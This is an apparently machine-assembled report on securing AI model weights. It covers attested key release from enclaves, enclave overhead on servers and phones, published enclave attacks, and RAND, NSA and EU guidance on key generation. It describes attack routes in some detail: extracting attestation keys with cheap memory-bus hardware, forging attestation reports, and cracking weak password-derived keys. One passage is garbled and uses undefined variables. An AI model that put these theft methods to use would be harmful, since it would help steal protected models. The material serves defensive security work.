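Someone who can edit the list of approved software can approve a program that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore compare three places where the key service could run.

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider that runs the model | Often supports attestation already | The provider, or an intruder in the owner's cloud account, can change the rules |
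| The model owner's own machine | The cloud provider cannot change the rules | The owner has to build and secure the service, and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | The enclave may have nowhere to keep the key when it restarts |

In the paper's example of the first weakness, an intruder takes over the owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the policy to allow their own request. Neither the encryption nor the enclave prevents this.

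If a company replaces a flawed enclave program but leaves the old measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, obtain the key through the normal process and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". A broker must also refuse enclaves in debug mode, which lets the machine's administrator inspect them.

For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. This leaves an attacker fewer opportunities to send a request. Under similar requirements that NVIDIA publishes for confidential servers, the broker must release nothing if any piece of evidence fails to match, and must log releases without recording the keys.

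The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a reference design rather than how Anthropic runs Claude, so it is weak evidence of what laboratories do. Some cloud companies sell services of this kind. Corvex (2026) announced one in which the model's developer checks the attestation before releasing a key. The service sends the key using ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method. CoreWeave lets customers keep their keys in their own systems and require attestation before releasing them. It plans to extend enclaves to NVIDIA's newer Rubin processors.

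### What enclaves cost on servers

Calculating on encrypted numbers can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary calculation. Enclaves slow a model down much less. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured how much enclaves slow down versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They tested TDX and SGX, an older Intel system that protects a single program, and compared them with a graphics processor.

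| Hardware | Slowdown compared with no enclave |
|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| Intel TDX, one processor | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| Intel TDX, two processors | 12.1% to 23.8% |
| NVIDIA H100 graphics processor | 4% to 8% |

Part of TDX's overhead comes from running the model in a virtual machine, which slowed it by 1.8% to 5.4% even without security features. SGX avoids that slowdown but is harder to use with complex software. With TDX, the owner must also trust a whole operating system inside the enclave, where any flaw could expose the weights.

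Two processors do worse because the server encrypts all data passing between them, and because Intel's drivers did not reliably keep data in the memory of the processor that needed it. The largest model didn't fit in one processor's memory, and with TDX it exceeded the researchers' limit for comfortable reading, 200 milliseconds per word.

On the graphics processor, the slowdown shrank as the model handled longer inputs or more requests at once. A busy service would therefore lose little speed. The largest commercial models are bigger than any in this study and run on many graphics processors, so their slowdown could differ.

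### TZ-LLM on phones

Phones have less spare memory, and their enclaves were not built for language models. Most phones use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal part for apps and a secure part for small trusted programs. *TZ-LLM* describes a way to run a language model entirely in the secure part, so the decrypted weights never enter memory that an app or the phone's owner can read.

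TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory. An eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model needs about 8 GB, which a phone cannot reserve permanently without leaving too little for other apps. If the phone frees the memory each time the user asks a question, the model starts late. In tests, starting the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing the memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Including the time needed to read the file, protection could delay the first word by 11.6 seconds.

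TZ-LLM hides most of this delay by loading and decrypting the next layers while the processor works on the earlier ones. This is possible because a language model always uses its weights in the same order. TZ-LLM also keeps the first layers loaded between questions if there is enough memory.

The other difficulty is the neural processor, a chip that runs models and that normal apps also need. Without it, the Llama model took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The chip's full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and if it ran in the secure part, a flaw in any line could expose the weights. The researchers left that driver in the normal part, where it schedules work, and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that takes over the chip only to run the protected model.

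Compared with running the same models unprotected, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first word and slowed the rest of the answer by 1.3% to 4.9%, depending on the model and the task. The comparison is fair because the unprotected version also overlapped its loading steps. But the tests ran on a small development board, not a commercial phone, and a phone maker would have to adopt the design before app developers could rely on it.

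TZ-LLM also leaves physical attacks on memory out of scope, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It therefore protects a model from an owner who has taken control of the phone's operating system, as in the studies that copied models from apps, but not from one who can read the memory chips.

### Attacks on enclaves

The most serious published attack on server enclaves is TEE.fail, from October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device between a server's memory and its motherboard to watch the data passing between them. They built the device for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

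The device captures only encrypted data. But Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory without a nonce, so the same value at the same location always has the same encrypted form. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, which was enough to work out secret keys as the chips used them. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory.

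The researchers obtained an attestation key from an Intel server that had every security update and that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. They did not extract a key from NVIDIA's hardware, but forged Intel reports let them present an attestation from a graphics processor in another computer as their own. Their programs then passed the checks while running without any protection.

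The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. A technician who can open the case but has no administrator account could not carry out the attack alone, while someone who owns the server has both kinds of access.

The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail only weeks after two other attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM and WireTap, which affect servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first such attack on the current DDR5 memory.

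Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their enclaves will stop physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change how existing chips encrypt memory. Both companies had said this about physical attacks before, but many of their customers were using enclaves because they didn't trust whoever had physical possession of the server.

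Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents BadFuse, an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key so that a flaw in old firmware should not endanger the keys of newer versions. The researchers ran their own code on outdated firmware and extracted the secret from which the chip derives all these keys. An attacker with that secret could presumably sign reports for an up-to-date version while running an old one.

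A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists further software flaws. In February 2025, Google found that AMD chips would accept malicious updates to their microcode, their lowest-level instructions. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted model weights from an enclave by observing encrypted memory, without needing the model's key or an attestation key.

### Why a stolen attestation key is enough

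Guessing an attestation key is as hopeless as guessing a random AES key. AMD's chips sign with an elliptic curve called P-384, which would take an ordinary computer about 2¹⁹² steps to break. A thief who extracts the attestation key from a chip doesn't have to guess that key or the model's key.

The broker receives only a signature and the values it covers. A thief who has a can choose their own P, copy m from the approved program and use the broker's n. The signature is valid, so the broker encrypts k for the thief, who decrypts it on an ordinary computer and opens the stolen file. This works however long k is. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest has the same limit, and that OPAQUE refers users to research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

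A broker that accepts any up-to-date Intel chip will accept an attestation key from a chip the thief owns, so the thief doesn't need to touch the server that runs the model. Chrapek and colleagues list a price of $2,130 for one processor from the generation that TEE.fail broke. With memory, a motherboard and the $1,000 device, the equipment would probably cost much less than the $48,000 that an average search for a 64-bit key costs on rented graphics cards. The thief also needs the encrypted file and whatever login the broker requires.

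If an attestation key is stolen, revoking its certificate makes the broker reject it, but someone first has to discover the theft. The broker logs the false request, but it looks much like a genuine one.

A more useful defence is to accept only particular chips. Chuang and colleagues say that some blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved individual processors in secure buildings, or checks that a chip is in a known data centre. The chip in the garage would then fail even with a valid signature. The thief would have to extract a key from a listed chip, which usually means getting into the data centre.

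### Which thieves this stops

| Thief | Ordinary server with a key service | Enclave with attested release |
|---|---|---|
| Has a copy of the disk | Needs the key or a login that can obtain it | Also needs an approved enclave or a stolen attestation key |
| Administers the cloud server remotely | Can copy the weights from memory | Needs a flaw in the chip, its firmware or the approved program |
| Has the running server in hand | Can copy the weights from memory | May be able to extract keys with cheap equipment |
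| Can edit the broker's rules | Can obtain the key | Can obtain the key |

A strong key is already enough to stop someone who has only a copy of the disk. Attested release helps when that person also steals a login, because they can't use the login to get the key on unverified hardware.

Enclaves help most against theft by a remote cloud administrator, who can otherwise read a virtual machine's memory as an ordinary administrative task. To read an enclave's memory, the administrator has to find or buy an exploit for hardware that the chip makers keep repairing. BadFuse shows that such exploits are possible on older chips, so a broker should probably refuse Milan processors for a valuable model.

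Attested release is weakest against someone who has the hardware. This is a problem for the Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE's chief platform officer says "protects the model from the customer", because many of the intended customers want to run models on infrastructure they control. If the servers are in the customer's own building, the customer has the physical access and administrator account that TEE.fail requires. Releasing keys only to a list of approved chips doesn't prevent the attack, because the customer's chips are on the list.

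Such a customer may still be unwilling to try, because extracting the key takes skill and leaves the company open to a lawsuit if an employee talks. A developer can reasonably rely on these deterrents when licensing a model to a hospital or a bank, but not when giving it to a hostile government. Five months after TEE.fail, Corvex called protection "a certainty", which is too strong for any server whose operator might attack it physically. A developer can get closer to certainty by choosing a data centre whose operator has no wish to steal the model, and using the enclave to protect the weights from the operator's remote staff and anyone who breaks into their accounts.

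## What official guidance requires of those who store model weights

The main guidance documents for companies that store model weights all recommend encrypting the weights, but they differ in how much they specify about the key. None of them is a law, though one helps companies comply with EU law.

To compare the guidance documents, suppose a firm makes its AES-256 key by applying a single hash to a password of eight random lower-case letters. One graphics card can find that password within about 21 seconds. If a document permits this key, complying with it is not enough to protect a model from key search.

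### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed advice is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff at AI companies. The report describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below. A company at any level should also have all the measures from the lower levels.

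| Level | Attackers it should stop | Does it rule out the eight-letter password? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Probably |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Probably |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Yes |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes |

At level 1, RAND recommends at least 128-bit encryption for weights in storage or crossing an untrusted network. The firm's AES-256 exceeds this, but RAND sets no rule at this level for how to generate the key. For passwords in general, it advises a minimum length, often eight characters, and some complexity, often a number and both upper- and lowercase letters. A first name followed by a birth year would meet those requirements and be easier to guess than eight random letters.

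RAND's Level 2 calls for "at least 256-bit strength encryption" in storage. Using a decryption key should require authentication, and the company should keep all keys in a key management system. RAND's example of authentication is a key generated from a password, but no password that people can easily remember has 256 bits of strength. A password that strong would need twenty random words from a list of 7,776.

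RAND also suggests that companies at level 2 enforce passwords with at least 60 bits of entropy, or about 13 random letters. The firm's password has only 37.6 bits. A model's password should be at least as strong as the one for office email, so the firm should meet this standard even though RAND gives 60 bits only as an example and lists it under the security of networks and assets other than weights.

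Even a 60-bit password may not be enough. If the firm hashed it only once, finding it would take about 16,000 card-hours on average, or $8,000 at 50 cents an hour. With 600,000 iterations of PBKDF2, the same search would cost about $4.8 billion. RAND doesn't specify a key derivation function, although that choice can determine whether the search is affordable. It does suggest changing passwords every several months, but this would not protect a copy somebody has already stolen.

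RAND also lets the firm generate the key from a separate authentication device, with or without a password. If the device contributes a random 128-bit secret, a thief who has only the file cannot practically guess the key, even if the password is weak.

Level 3 adds rules about where to keep keys. A machine that stores weights or keys should not run less secure software or serve other organisations, as cloud servers often do. The company also needs two independent layers of security, each strong enough to protect the weights if the other fails completely. Reviewers should test each layer separately and count the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. A company that counts encryption as one of its layers therefore needs a strong password even if it also has a firewall.

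At this level RAND also recommends measures to prevent anyone from copying the file. In one arrangement, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out at most 400 KB an hour. Copying the 812 GB Llama model at that rate would take about 230 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would accept a copy with only 4 bits per weight, which would shorten the time to 58 years.

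### Random keys at levels 4 and 5

RAND first rules out the firm's password at level 4, where passwords and keys must have at least 128 bits of entropy and come from a strong random generator. Although the number is smaller, this rule is much stricter than the 256-bit requirement at level 2 because it limits how easy the key is to guess. A company at level 4 must meet both rules, which it can do with a random 256-bit key.

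Level 4 also includes confidential computing, "when available". The key that encrypts the weights should be created inside a trusted execution environment and never leave it. The environment should run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key. Taken literally, the first requirement excludes a key broker that stores the key elsewhere and sends it to approved machines. It would also require a company to encrypt the model separately for each trusted execution environment.

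For level 4, RAND requires the enclave to resist physical attacks, and it noted in 2024 that graphics processors with confidential computing did not. Intel and AMD do not promise that their server processors will resist them either, and the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from both companies' processors. A company that buys ordinary enclave servers therefore does not meet level 4.

For level 5, RAND proposes either a completely isolated network or special hardware that stores the weights, not just their keys, and can run the model without ever releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device and said that no company could reach level 5 in 2024. It asks for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. That standard has only four levels, so a company couldn't comply with this part as written.

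A company at level 5 must also have no way to recover a lost key. RAND's experts had warned that some staff, such as those in legal or operations departments, may have emergency access to every encryption key, which lets an attacker bypass the other defences. The rule removes that danger, but it also appears to forbid splitting a spare key among several employees. This may be reasonable for a model that could help build biological weapons, but most companies would probably accept a small risk of theft to keep a backup key.

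### How RAND rates attacks on passwords and encryption

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and has experts estimate how likely different attackers are to succeed with each. It considers attacks on passwords common, and attackers can automate the guessing for "dollars at most" per attack. The 10 million most common passwords account for 54% of all passwords. If that share holds for model files, a thief with one graphics card would have better than even odds of opening a file within ten minutes, even at 600,000 iterations of PBKDF2. People may choose better passwords for a valuable model than for a website, so the true odds are probably lower.

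RAND notes that requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone, can stop simple password guessing. This works for logins but not for a stolen file.

RAND expects that only a few capable states could break a fundamental encryption method. But it warns that a security system has many other parts, including key and nonce generation, and that finding the weakest part may be easier than defeating any particular one. The Debian and Akira failures support this, since neither required anyone to break a cipher.

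### The joint agency guidance and RAND's control list

The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with six other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance is for organisations that run AI systems made by others. In a press release, the NSA (2024) described the intended readers more narrowly as owners of US national security systems and companies in the defence industry.

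The agencies advise encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, which can then decrypt on demand. For archived models, they recommend storing the keys in such a module or a secure vault, so that nobody can get both the encrypted model and its key from the same place. They also recommend that two people approve access to the weights and that organisations permanently delete keys they no longer need.

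The firm could follow the storage advice exactly and still derive its key from its password. Many hardware modules can import a key as well as generate one, so the firm could hash its eight-letter password and load the result into a module. A thief with the encrypted file could still guess the password without the module. The agencies advise teaching staff "strong password management", but they don't define a strong password.

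The agencies also suggest encrypting safetensors files to protect both their secrecy and their integrity. Protecting integrity requires either an authenticated encryption mode, such as GCM, or a separate signature. The agencies recommend signatures in the same passage.

RAND's later list of controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is shorter and less specific than its five levels. For a deployed model, it recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using cryptography while generating and storing them, and using hardware-based encryption at rest. The firm's file satisfies the first of these. Hardware-based encryption might remove the problem if the hardware generates its own random key, but none of these controls mentions keys.

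### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a chapter of a larger code for developers of general-purpose AI models. It covers models that might create what EU law calls systemic risks, such as helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks. It would not normally cover a bank's fraud detector or a phone app's face recogniser.

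The encryption rules cover "unreleased model parameters", which presumably means weights the developer has not published, even if customers can use the model through a website. Companies that sign the Code agree to encrypt these weights in transit and in storage "as appropriate", with "at least 256-bit security", and to store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security chip, found in most modern computers, that protects keys for that machine.

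Signatories also agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Where appropriate, they must run the model in an attested trusted execution environment.

Whether the firm complies depends on what "256-bit security" means. Cryptographers normally use such phrases to describe how much work it takes to break a system. By that measure, the firm's file has about 38 bits of security and does not comply. But the firm could argue that the phrase describes the cipher, and that AES-256 qualifies wherever the key came from. Storing the key on a TPM would not resolve the question, because many TPMs can also protect imported keys.

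Under the strict reading, a signatory could break the rule on strength by following the rule on storage. Many TPMs use AES-128 to encrypt the keys they protect, which limits the whole arrangement to 128 bits. This doesn't endanger the model, because a 128-bit search is infeasible. A more workable reading would require AES-256 with a random key and accept 128 bits of strength for the encryption that protects that key.

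The firm's bigger problem is that the rule is meant to prevent unauthorised access to stored weights, and a password that a thief can find in 21 seconds does not do that, however the rule is interpreted.

Developers do not have to sign the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, with powers to demand information or recall a model. The Act itself requires only an adequate level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. A company that ignores the Code's rules on keys therefore does not automatically break the law, but it would have to show that its own protection is adequate.

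The Code may also influence companies that never sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this chapter could shape what people around the world expect of AI developers.

### What AI companies have promised

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to stronger protection as their models become more capable. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, as early examples. It wrote that such frameworks had not yet set out concrete plans for security, and offered its five levels as a rough blueprint.

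That assessment is more than two years old, so it is not evidence of what the companies promise now. It does show that outsiders cannot tell from a company's promise to protect a model against criminals or states whether the company made its key at random. In a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, where RAND still accepts keys made from passwords.

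### Whether the rules should be more exact

| Guidance | Key strength | Making the key | Storing the key | Releasing the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 2 | 256-bit encryption, 60-bit passwords | Password or device | Key management system | After authentication |
| RAND, level 4 | At least 128 bits of entropy | Strong random generator | Enclave, when available | Never outside the enclave |
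| RAND's control list | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| NSA and partners | No rule | No rule | Hardware module or secure vault | For decryption on demand |
| EU Code | 256-bit security | No rule | TPM | Decryption only for legitimate use |

One argument for general wording is that companies differ. RAND warns that a detailed checklist may distract a company from its own weaknesses, and says its security levels should inform security teams' judgement without replacing it. The NSA and its partners likewise tell organisations to adapt the advice to the threats they face, and expect best practices to change as the technology does.

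Exact numbers can also become outdated, as NIST's 2010 minimum of 1,000 iterations did. A general document can leave such details to specialist standards, which experts revise more often. The agencies tell readers to follow existing security practice.

These are good reasons to leave iteration counts out of an AI security code, but much weaker reasons to leave out how to make a key. RAND covers that in one sentence at level 4, and its figure of 128 bits will probably remain adequate for decades. A random key also costs a company almost nothing compared with armed guards or a new kind of hardware module, so there is little reason to reserve it for companies that expect attacks by foreign states.

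An auditor can't tell from the key itself that it came from an eight-letter password, so even one who would reject such a password would have to ask how the firm made the key. Auditors are more likely to ask if the rules require an answer.
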